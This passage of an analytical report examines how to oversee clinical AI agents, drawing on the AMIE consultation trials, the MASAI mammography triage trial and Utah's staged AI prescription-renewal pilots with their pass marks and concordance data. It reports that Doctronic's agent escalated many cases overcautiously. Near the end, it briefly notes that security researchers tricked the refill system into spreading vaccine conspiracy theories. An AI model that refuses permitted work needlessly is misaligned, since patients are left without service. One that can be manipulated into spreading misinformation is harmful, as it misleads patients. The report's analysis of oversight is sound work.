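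The ratings measure the average quality of a note, but a clinic mainly wants a reviewer to catch rare dangerous mistakes, and 60 scenarios contain few of those. The ratings therefore don't show that review is useless. Clinics should tell reviewers where the agent is weak, so that they don't spend their time rewriting its best work.

Overseeing AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text. The time for full consultations comes from an earlier study, and typed consultations are probably slower than spoken ones, so the saving over an ordinary visit could be smaller. AMIE's notes were longer than the clinicians' and took slightly more time to review. In interviews, overseers said reviewing and editing took significant effort, and they wanted more ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly.

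Delayed review protects patients only if the agent withholds its advice. Raters found no consultation in which AMIE had definitely given individual advice, but in 10% they found something that might count, such as a suggestion to keep a more detailed log of blood-pressure readings. The boundary is hard to draw, and three people who labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations agreed on only 80% of them. A clinic would have to define "advice" with examples and test the agent against them, because any advice the agent gives during the consultation reaches the patient unreviewed.

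The results justify trying delayed review with real patients whose advice can wait. They don't show that AMIE is better than clinicians at their usual work, since both human groups had to type their questions and withhold their conclusions, which few had practised. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded both this trial and the clinic study that followed.

### A supervisor who can stop the conversation

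Between April and November 2025, Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE with real patients who had booked urgent visits at a primary-care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each patient had a typed conversation with AMIE up to five days before the visit. Unlike the guardrailed version, this one told patients possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician. A physician reading the transcript the next day would have been too late to stop a harmful statement, so the researchers used live supervision.

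Seven internists shared the supervision. They watched through a video call in which the patient shared a screen, and they kept their own cameras and microphones off. They had instructions to stop the conversation for any of four reasons:

- immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else
- significant distress related to the conversation
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
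- a request from the patient to stop

After each conversation, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The researchers paused after the first ten patients to check that the supervision worked.

Of the 114 patients who started, 100 completed the conversation, and no supervisor stopped one. Supervisors spoke up three times: once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The study appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. For that version, TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* and Libnanews' *AMIE* report different counts, with one invented statement and clinical clarifications in five conversations.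 By either count, supervisors had something to add in roughly three to six conversations out of 100, which describes their contribution better than the absence of stops does.

There were no stops in 100 conversations, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 50 conversations, the researchers replaced AMIE's underlying model with a faster one because replies had become slow. Each version handled only about 50 conversations, so the true rate for either one could be as high as nearly 6%.

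The result is also weak evidence of how vigilant the supervisors were. Nobody planted dangerous statements, so the record would look the same whether a supervisor missed one or had nothing to stop. Some harm may come from statements a supervisor wouldn't stop. According to Libnanews, one clinician feared that mentioning lymphoma among the possible diagnoses had made a patient anxious.

Five of the seven supervisors gave interviews. They described AMIE as thorough and generally in line with their own view of the case, and compared it to a resident (a doctor still in training) who works best under clear supervision. Most of the trouble they reported came before the conversation, with logins, screen sharing and microphone permissions. Older patients often took a long time because they typed slowly or had long lists of medicines. The supervisors also raised three dangers that they had not seen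 in the study. AMIE might judge urgent cases poorly, it might encourage health anxiety, and clinicians might fix on its first suggestion.

The patient's own clinician was supposed to provide a second, delayed review by reading the transcript and a summary before the visit. In 16 of the 60 returned questionnaires, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read either. Research staff sent the documents by email, outside the clinic's record system. A clinic that relies on delayed review should block the next step until someone has opened the case, as the guardrailed system did by holding back the message.

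The study supports a larger trial only if a physician is still present to supervise. Staff had screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental-health complaints. None of the participants needed emergency care, so the study did not test how AMIE or its supervisors would handle an emergency.

Two other Google trials of AMIE don't settle how to supervise it, because they compared it with physicians and didn't compare forms of oversight. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared it with 21 primary-care physicians across 100 simulated cases with several visits each, and specialists judged its treatment decisions to be no worse than the physicians'. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, August 2026) described 300 consultations with actors, in which raters put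 a video version on a par with physicians. A randomised study with real patients could provide better evidence. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced one in February with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, and the study was still running in August.

### A score that decides how many radiologists look

The software in MASAI is an image classifier, not an agent. It scores mammograms and marks suspicious areas, but it can't recall a woman for more tests or send her a result. The trial is still relevant to overseeing agents because it tested, with real patients, whether a clinic can safely use a score to decide how much human review a case gets, as it does when it uses a routing signal.

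Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software scored the mammograms of half the women from 1 to 10, with about a tenth at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 or more they could also see the software's marks after first looking at the mammogram without them. They could refer any doubtful case to a meeting of two radiologists. If the software failed to process a mammogram, two radiologists read it as usual.

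If 900 of every 1,000 mammograms are read once and 100 are read twice, the total is 1,100 readings instead of 2,000. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the actual reduction in reading work, including the meetings, was 44.2%. The review also reports that 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women with the software, compared with 5.0 with standard reading.

Detection rates alone can't show that the arrangement is safe, because the single readings might have missed cancers that a second radiologist would have seen. Gommers and colleagues also counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 with standard reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 and 93, respectively.

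The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper end was just below the limit of 1.20. This shows that the arrangement was not much worse than standard reading, but not that it reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity was higher with the software (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

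The researchers planned to check the results after 80,000 women and continue the trial only if the software group had more than three detected cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, so the trial continued. A clinic that reduces its review of renewals could similarly write down beforehand which result would make it restore the previous level of review.

Every mammogram in MASAI still had at least one human reader, so the trial doesn't support releasing low-scored cases unread. The software both sorted the mammograms and marked possible cancers for the radiologists, and the trial didn't measure these effects separately. A single reader without the marks might have done worse. All the mammograms were taken with one make of X-ray machine and read at one site, and the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

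### Live or delayed review

The right moment for review depends on when the agent could first do harm. In Boston, AMIE could have alarmed or misled a patient at any point in the conversation, so a supervisor had to be present throughout. The guardrailed version withholds its conclusions from the patient, so a physician can check them hours later. A clinic can therefore often avoid live supervision by restricting what its agent may say or do before the review.

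Suppose the clinic's agent interviews 30 patients a day for 20 minutes each. A physician would need ten hours a day to supervise the interviews live. Reviewing them afterward would take six hours if each review took 60% as long as the conversation, roughly as in Vedadi and colleagues' trial.

Delaying review is also risky. A patient who reports chest pain to the agent in the evening can't wait for a physician to read the note the next morning. In Vedadi and colleagues' trial, the overseers often added advice to seek more urgent care, and in a real clinic some of that advice would have come too late. A clinic that uses delayed review needs a fixed rule that sends patients with listed warning signs to emergency care and alerts a person immediately. The rule works only if the agent asks the right questions. AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs on the examiners' lists, more than either human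 group, though even a good clinician wouldn't ask about all of them.

One option in between is to check replies within minutes. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over the conversation. A check within minutes might have been enough for the three remarks in the Boston study, since none of them required stopping the conversation. A check at the visit, up to five days later, would have been too late for the patient who needed to know when to seek emergency care.

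Most renewals can wait until the next day, so they rarely need a live supervisor. But if the agent also asks patients about side effects, the clinic should treat that conversation as a separate class of action with its own emergency rule.

### One reviewer or two

Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader. That is about one extra cancer for every 2,300 extra readings, which is why it is appealing to reserve second readers for the cases that need them. In earlier studies with the same software, the tenth of mammograms that the software scored highest contained 87–90% of the cancers detected at screening, but only 45% of the interval cancers.

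A clinic could apply the same idea to dose changes. At two minutes per review, having two reviewers check each of 1,000 dose changes would take about 67 hours. Having one reviewer check them all and a second check the riskiest 100 would take about 37. Whether this is safe depends on how well the risk score finds the agent's errors. If the riskiest tenth contains only a fifth of the errors, the other four-fifths get only one reviewer. The confidence scores in the READY study were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a clinic shouldn't expect such scores to concentrate errors in the riskiest group as well as MASAI's software concentrated cancers.

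It also matters what the second reader sees. In MASAI, the second radiologist knew the first one's opinion, and both knew the software's score, which could make them more likely to follow wrong AI advice. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different design, used in the ScreenTrustCAD trial. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's score was above a set threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This design can catch cases the radiologists miss while keeping their first judgements independent of the software, but it doesn't reduce the number of readings.

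For its most dangerous class, a clinic could have the pharmacist decide before seeing the agent's proposal. Doing the same for routine renewals would use up most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Generalist or specialist

None of the three studies compared generalist with specialist reviewers, so the evidence is indirect. The reviewers in Vedadi and colleagues' study were experienced generalists, and their edits rarely improved AMIE's diagnoses. If an agent already diagnoses about as well as a generalist, review by a generalist may do little to improve its diagnoses, and review by a specialist might do more.

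Generalists also know things that an agent may not. In Boston, independent raters found no significant difference between AMIE's diagnoses and those of the patients' own clinicians, but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage, because they saw the patient and the medical record as well as the AMIE transcript. A clinic might therefore have its own physician check whether a plan suits the patient and local services, and have a specialist review the agent's proposals on specialised drugs, such as those that prevent transplant rejection.

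Experience matters more when a reviewer works alone. In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years in breast imaging could read the single-reading list, which excluded one of the trial's 16 radiologists. A clinic can set a more direct requirement by measuring whether a pharmacist catches planted errors. Job titles and confidence are weaker guides than such a test. In the trial of guardrailed AMIE, nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than early-career physicians on many ratings, although the physicians were usually more confident in their diagnoses and plans. The groups differed in experience, and they were interviewing patients rather than reviewing an agent, so the result doesn't justify preferring one profession.

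### What actors and small samples can't show

Actors make a fair comparison possible, because three clinicians can see the "same" patient and the right answer is known. But actors follow a scenario, and real patients may not. In Boston, two people who had booked for one problem wanted to discuss another, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. Both topics were outside the study's limits, and the staff's screening had missed them. An actor also can't get worse overnight, take the wrong tablets after misunderstanding the final message, or return six weeks later with a disease that everyone had overlooked. A simulated trial can therefore measure whether a reviewer chose the right plan, but not how much harm the review prevented.

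The real patients in Boston also trusted AMIE consistently less than the actors in earlier studies did. Fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. A patient who doesn't trust the system may leave out a symptom, and a reviewer who reads only the transcript won't know. Even these patients were a selected group. They needed a laptop or desktop computer and had to speak English, were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients, and knew that a physician was watching.

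Small samples give little information about how often rare events happen. The Boston result doesn't rule out that a supervisor would need to stop 3% of conversations, which would be almost one a day in a clinic with 30 conversations a day. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women because interval cancers affect fewer than two in 1,000.

Few clinics can run a trial of that size, but a clinic can compare two arrangements on its own cases if it chooses a more common outcome. If delayed review let through errors in 2% of cases and live review in 1%, the clinic would need about 2,300 cases under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it planted errors for reviewers to find, about 80 under each arrangement would be enough to tell a detection rate of 80% from one of 60%. The clinic should assign cases at random, so that the harder ones don't all go to the same arrangement.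 In the MASAI trial, radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

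## Releasing an agent in stages: prescription renewals in Utah

A clinic can collect evidence while it reduces supervision in stages, instead of running a trial. Staff first review every action before it takes effect. If the results are good enough, they review every action after it takes effect, and later only a sample. Utah has written this sequence into contracts for agents that renew prescriptions.

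Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree to waive specific state rules while a company tests a product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement lasts at most 12 months and can be extended up to twice. The Division of Professional Licensing, which regulates clinicians, must also sign. The state's first agreement on prescriptions, with Doctronic, became public in January 2026. An agreement with Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic that uses AI, followed in April. These agreements waive only state rules. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but that doesn't settle what federal law requires.

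### What the agents may do

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025 despite its title, describes the whole renewal process. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software then checks Surescripts, a service that holds prescription records, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Otherwise the agent asks whether the drug is working, whether the patient has had the necessary blood tests, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It then either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or escalates the case.

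Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a Doctronic physician. This adds a check by someone outside the company, although the pharmacist has no duty to repeat the assessment.

Legion's agent does a narrower job. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compares the two agreements in a fact sheet, and the table adds details from Doctronic's contract.

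| | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | About 190 common medicines, from asthma inhalers to blood-pressure tablets | Psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants |
| Outside the agent's authority | Controlled substances, new prescriptions, changes to treatment | Controlled substances, benzodiazepines, antipsychotics, new prescriptions, dose changes |
| Reasons to escalate | Conflicting information, complexity above a set threshold, possible complications from the drug, a request by the patient or pharmacist | Suicidality, severe side effects, signs of mania, pregnancy, a request by the patient |
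| Physician reviews before sending | First 250 patients | First 250 requests |
| Physician reviews after sending | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Later supervision | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random monthly sample |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure | Over 98% of the 250, then over 99% of the 1,000 |

Legion's reasons to escalate are easier to test than Doctronic's. A tester can write 50 test cases with pregnant patients and count how many the agent escalates. Doctronic's contract doesn't define the threshold for "clinical complexity", so an outsider can't tell from it which cases the agent should have escalated.

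### Doctronic's missing pass mark

Doctronic has to report concordance, the share of cases in which a reviewing physician agrees with the agent, separately for requests the agent accepts and requests it denies. Separate figures are useful because wrong renewals and wrong refusals do different kinds of harm. But the contract doesn't state how high concordance must be before physicians stop checking renewals in advance.

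The Office must approve the change, so reaching 250 doesn't automatically reduce supervision. The Office can also weigh how serious the disagreements were. Ten cases in which the physician wanted a recent blood test may matter less than two in which the renewal could have caused a stroke. A fixed pass mark doesn't account for this difference. But without one, officials can decide what is good enough after seeing the results, when the company and the state have both invested in the pilot. It would be better to set a numerical minimum in advance and still let the Office refuse an agent that reaches it.

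The contract's threshold of 250 originally covered all drugs together, since the signed text refers to the first 250 patients "processed through the system". In January, however, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported, citing Politico, that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The state has since changed the rule, and each medication group now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

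Doctronic's list of permitted drugs has at least nine classes. If the first 250 renewals had been spread evenly among nine, each class would have had about 28. A class with no disagreements in 28 renewals could still have a true disagreement rate of 10%. With no disagreements in 250 renewals, the upper limit falls to about 1.2%.

Drugs in the same group can still carry different risks. If the groups follow the classes in the contract, aspirin is grouped with apixaban and rivaroxaban, which are much stronger at preventing blood clots. An agent could complete its 250 reviewed renewals mostly on aspirin and then renew apixaban without prior review. Sertraline, an antidepressant, is in the same class as melatonin, a sleep aid. A clinic copying the scheme should group drugs by the harm a wrong renewal could do, and check that the riskier ones make up a reasonable share of the test.

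### What Legion's pass marks can detect

To score over 98% on 250 requests, Legion can have at most four disagreements. That is a rate of 1.6%, but the true rate could be as high as 3.6%, by the exact binomial bound. The test is therefore too small for a pass to show that physicians would reject fewer than 2% of the agent's decisions.

On the next 1,000 requests, Legion can have at most nine disagreements. The table shows how often agents with different true rates would pass each test. The last column assumes that every request ends in a renewal.

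| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing on 250 | Chance of passing on the next 1,000 | Disputed renewals sent during the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 5 |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 10 |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 20 |
| 3% | 13% | Under 0.1% | 30 |

The first test passes about one in eight agents with a 3% disagreement rate and rejects about one in nine with a 1% rate. The larger test catches nearly all of the 3% agents that the first one passes, so an agent that reaches monthly sampling probably has a low enough disagreement rate to justify it. But by the time a 3% agent failed the larger test, patients would already have received about 30 disputed renewals. The harm depends on how quickly physicians review each case. A review the same evening might catch an error before the patient takes any wrong tablets, while a review at the end of the month might not.

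The pass marks are also strict enough that good agents can fail. An agent that disagrees with physicians exactly 1% of the time fails the larger test more than half the time. To be confident of passing, a company needs an agent with a true disagreement rate of about 0.5%.

All of this assumes that the physician notices every error. If 3% of an agent's decisions are wrong and the physician notices only half of them, the recorded disagreement rate is 1.5%, and the agent's chance of passing a review of 250 decisions rises from 13% to 68%. A clinic that uses such a pass mark should therefore plant errors among the 250 decisions. Neither agreement's published terms require this.

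Including escalated cases can also weaken the test. If 28% of Legion's requests went to a clinician, as Doctronic's did early on, only 180 of the 250 would be proposed renewals. Four disagreements among those 180 would be consistent with a true disagreement rate of 5%. A clinic should therefore count only proposed renewals toward the 250 and judge escalations separately.

### What the first months showed

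Before the pilot, the best-known evidence for Doctronic's system was a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of cases and its most likely diagnosis matched in 81%. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce cited a match of more than 99% in support of the programme. But choosing a treatment for a new complaint differs from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug for another 90 days, so the study provides little evidence about renewals.

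The state then released results for the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

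The Office welcomed the overcaution. That is reasonable for a new agent, because an unnecessary escalation takes a few minutes of a physician's time and delays the patient somewhat. But about nine of every 100 requests went to a physician unnecessarily, which reduces the benefit of a service designed to save physicians' time.

"Agreement" can mean several things in these results. The table applies four definitions to the same cases.

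| What counts as agreement | Concordance |
|---|---|
| The physician would send the recommended renewal | 91% of renewals |
| The physician agrees with the renewal or the escalation | 85% of all cases |
| As above, but an overcautious escalation also counts | 94% of all cases |
| As above, but a request for more information also counts | 100% of all cases |

The first definition matters most for safety, because only a renewal puts a drug in the patient's hands. A 91% rate is far below the marks in Legion's agreement. However, a physician who asks for a kidney result might approve the renewal after seeing it, so the other 9% aren't all dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports on its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that none of the disagreements in the early reports was rated above "minor-to-moderate" risk, but Doctronic made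 these ratings itself.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that this and the small sample limit what the results can show, and that the state has started an independent review.

### The company's 97%

By September, Doctronic had received 2,317 refill requests, and the AI had completed fewer than 600. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained these data, which the public radio station KUER published on 22 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises them. Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the agent over 13 renewals that raised safety concerns. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events.

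The 13 renewals are consistent with the 97% agreement rate. If the AI had completed 600 renewals, 97% agreement would leave 18 disagreements, which could include all 13. But 13 in 600 is 2.2%, and the rate is higher if physicians reviewed fewer than 600. Legion would fail its first test at a 2.2% rate, and also with 97% agreement.

The rise in agreement from 91% to 97% is harder to explain. The agent may have improved, or Doctronic may have removed the cases that caused most of the disagreement. The company may also be using a broader definition of agreement. If it counts escalations, or doesn't count requests for more information, its score could rise without any change in the agent's decisions. A clinic that receives a figure like this from a vendor should ask how many renewals it covers, how many the physician would not have sent, and why in each case.

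It is also unclear why the agent completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests (at most 26%) when it recommended renewal for 72% of cases in the early results. Many patients may have dropped out, asked for a drug that isn't on the list, or failed the identity check. If so, the patients who got through had simple cases and good paperwork, and the agent may agree with physicians less often on the rest.

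The absence of known adverse events is weak evidence that the agent is safe. Physicians reviewed renewals before they went out, so the result reflects the agent and the physicians together. The contract also requires Doctronic to report only the adverse events it becomes aware of, and a patient whose kidneys slowly get worse may never connect this to a renewal. Even with perfect reporting, no events in 600 renewals would be consistent with a true rate of 0.5%.

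The low volume would make later supervision almost useless. Doctronic completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, an average of at most 67 a month. A monthly review of 5–10% would cover three to seven of them. If 3% of the renewals were wrong, a sample of seven would contain no errors about 81% of the time. Utah's percentages make sense for a service with thousands of renewals a month, but a small clinic should set a minimum number of cases instead.

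### How often physicians agree with each other

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that clinicians reviewing the pilot agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is the best argument for treating 91% as a good score. If two careful physicians differ on 9% of renewals, nobody should expect an agent to agree with either one 98% of the time.

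The same finding raises a problem for Legion's pass marks. If physicians differ that often, an agent could reach 98% or 99% mainly because the reviewers see its decision first and go along with it. Legion covers fewer drugs and its patients are more alike, so its physicians may agree with each other more often. The state could find out by having two physicians judge the same 100 requests without seeing the agent's decisions. If they agree on only 91, reaching the pass mark doesn't show that the agent makes good decisions.

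Equal agreement rates don't prove equal safety, however. Two physicians might each make a few mistakes on different patients, while the agent consistently renews drugs for people whose blood tests are overdue. All three could have the same agreement rates, but only the agent's mistakes would affect the same kind of patient every time. The 13 renewals that both physicians rejected are therefore more informative than the overall percentage. The agent probably made a mistake in those cases, whereas an objection from only one physician may reflect a difference in habits.

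### Objections from doctors

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking for the programme's immediate suspension. They had learned of the programme only after it had started. They argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). At a meeting in March, the board's chair, Alan Smith, had said he was "very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

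The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the directors of the two agencies replied that a physician still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the proposal before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. KUER notes that the letter didn't give those reviewers' overall conclusions.

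This answers the claim that patients were at risk in April, provided that the reviewing physicians were catching errors. But it doesn't address the board's worry about what happens when prior review ends. The American College of Physicians made the same distinction in a joint letter, acknowledging that physicians were reviewing every renewal for now but objecting to the plan to later let renewals go ahead without a physician's approval. It argued that a doctor may notice that a patient is getting worse when handling a refill request. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

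The strength of the board's argument depends on what a human renewal involves. Much more is lost by replacing a doctor who reviews the patient's history and latest tests each time than by replacing a covering clinician who clicks through a queue of requests. The Office believes the second kind of renewal is common. Utah hasn't measured how often ordinary renewals in the state are wrong, so the pilot can show whether physicians agree with the agent but not whether patients are safer or less safe than before. A clinic can measure its own error rate by having its panel judge a sample of renewals its staff made before it started using the agent.

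Critics also object to who makes the decision. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a publication of Public Citizen, argues that state medical boards, not commerce departments, should decide how AI enters clinical practice. Perrone reported that the five-member board overseeing the programme consisted of AI specialists, with no doctors. The state says that the Medical Licensing Board has an advisory role and that the licensing division has to approve every agreement.

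The board gained influence after its protest. Its AI working group now meets regularly with the Office, which sends new proposals to the group and to outside clinicians before approving them. The state also offered to show the board the pilot's concordance and escalation data. If the state had consulted them before the launch, the board's members could have asked for a written pass mark when it would have been easiest to get.

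### Who pays for a wrong renewal

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, the legal scholar Michelle Mello credited the pilot for its safeguards but questioned who is accountable when the AI harms a patient. Normally the doctor who signs the prescription is responsible. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), she said courts haven't yet decided whether the company behind an AI system has the same responsibility. She also considers most of the permitted drugs low-risk.

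Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI, and the state's contract preserves patients' right to sue. But Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. For a patient who pays $4 per renewal, the limit would be $200. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) proposed removing the malpractice clause and the limit for renewals.

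Jaiswal, Gorijavolu, Hernandez-Boussard and Celi returned to the subject in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 31 August. According to Nonalgorithmic, they found that the terms still denied a physician–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. The state's FAQ now describes a ban on broad disclaimers of liability. A company that is liable for harmful renewals has a financial reason to keep reviewing renewals after the state stops requiring it.

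Mello also worries about what she calls scope creep. Once a regulator has accepted a system, its vendor may be able to change it substantially without the same scrutiny. Legion's 1,250 requests would provide little evidence of how a new model installed the following month would perform. Doctronic's contract requires written approval for changes to the proposal, but its description of the system is broad enough that the company could replace the underlying model without changing the wording.

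### Laboratory results the agent can't see

Jaiswal and colleagues' sharpest criticism is that the public materials don't show that the system can see a patient's laboratory results or physicians' notes. They write, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Suppose a patient takes metformin for diabetes and a new blood test shows that their kidneys are failing. Surescripts would show that the patient has been collecting metformin on time, and if the agent asked whether they had had the right tests, they could truthfully answer yes.

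The problem also affects the evidence from the pilot. According to TechTarget, physicians agreed with 91% of renewals based on the information the AI had gathered. If that information didn't include the kidney result, the physician would approve the same wrong renewal and record it as an agreement.

The Office accepts much of this. Its memorandum lists what a full health record could add, including test results, blood-pressure trends, new diagnoses, allergies, and notes that a specialist has stopped a drug. But it considers the pilot's limited information in line with ordinary practice. Emergency department clinicians often prescribe without a patient's full record, telehealth companies have for years refilled prescriptions for strangers, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without contacting the prescriber.

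The comparison is only partly convincing, as the memorandum also explains. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a pharmacist may know them. Doctronic's agent renews prescriptions for long-term treatment, where old test results and changes over time matter most.

The Office considered three options:

- **Require more information.** The agent could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's health record or the patient accepted a free video visit with a Doctronic clinician.
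- **Recommend it.** Doctronic would have to encourage the patient to share the record or book the free visit, and record the reason if the patient declined both.
- **Change nothing.**

The memorandum recommended using patients' records but did not require it, for three reasons. The list of drugs already excludes those for which records matter most, other ways of getting a renewal rely on similarly limited information, and the data from the pilot would probably be worth the remaining risk. It also warned that a requirement would shut out some of the people who most need the service, since 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider. It cites an estimate that 125,000 people die each year in the United States because patients don't take their drugs as prescribed. A stricter rule that leaves patients without blood-pressure tablets could therefore cause more harm than it prevents.

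But the 22.1% overstates the problem, because under the strict option a patient with no regular doctor could still get a renewal after the free video visit. The rule would exclude only patients whose record Doctronic couldn't get and who also refused the visit. Nobody knows how many that would be, but Doctronic now has to collect reasons for declining, which could provide an estimate.

The Office's claim that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring is hard to reconcile with the list. It includes metformin, which the same memorandum cites as an example of a drug for which kidney tests matter, as well as levothyroxine for the thyroid and the heart drug sacubitril-valsartan. If not requiring records is safe only when such drugs are excluded, the Office should either exclude them or require the test result.

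The memorandum proposes tighter limits for some riskier drugs. It would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and the state has since removed it, along with butalbital, a headache medicine. For the anti-clotting drugs apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the agent would have to ask before every refill about bleeding, declines in neurological function, new medicines that interact with the drug, and planned procedures. If the patient answered yes to any of these, the case would go to a physician. Patients would start with a 30-day supply, see a physician at about 90 days, and need current laboratory results on file. For chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug that can upset the balance of salts in the body, the rules would require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days.

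A clinic could adopt this approach for its own renewals more easily than Doctronic, because it already holds its patients' records.

According to Axios, security researchers announced in March that they had tricked the system behind the refill agent into spreading vaccine conspiracy theories. The Office considers harm to typical users unlikely and points to fixed blocks that prevent the agent from dispensing controlled substances. These blocks are a sensible defence for the drugs people are most likely to seek by deception, but they don't protect a patient who misunderstands a question or mistakenly reports having had a test.

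### From renewals to new prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, starting with about 148 drugs, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Expect Fitness will use AI to draft pelvic-floor exercise plans, mainly for women with incontinence or problems after childbirth. Licensed physical therapists will review the plans in the initial phase, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

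Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its agent starts treatments. It scores the acne in a photograph of the patient's face and chooses among eight creams and gels, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Zach Boyd, who directs the Office, described acne as common and comparatively low-risk. The agent can't prescribe tablets or treat children, pregnant or breastfeeding patients, or people with severe acne.

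According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they go out, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The state's published rules are stricter for the initial review, requiring two independent physicians to approve each prescription. To move to the next stage, a pilot of this kind needs at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", the conditions that should always make the agent stop.

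The 95% mark is lower than Legion's 98%, although Nolla's agent has more authority. The lower mark is defensible because physicians may reasonably choose different creams for the same patient, and a wrong choice rarely does much harm. But if the mark applied only to the first 100 patients, the agent could pass with five disagreements even if its true disagreement rate were 10%. The state refers to "hundreds of cases", which would give a better estimate.

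The rule on hard stops is more important, because giving a pregnant patient the wrong cream is worse than leaving a patient with dry skin. It is also hard to test on real patients. If ten of the first 100 should trigger a stop and the agent catches all ten, it could still miss about a quarter of such patients in the long run. Nolla could test the agent on 299 invented patients who should trigger a stop. If the agent caught them all, that would be enough to show a miss rate below 1% on similar cases.

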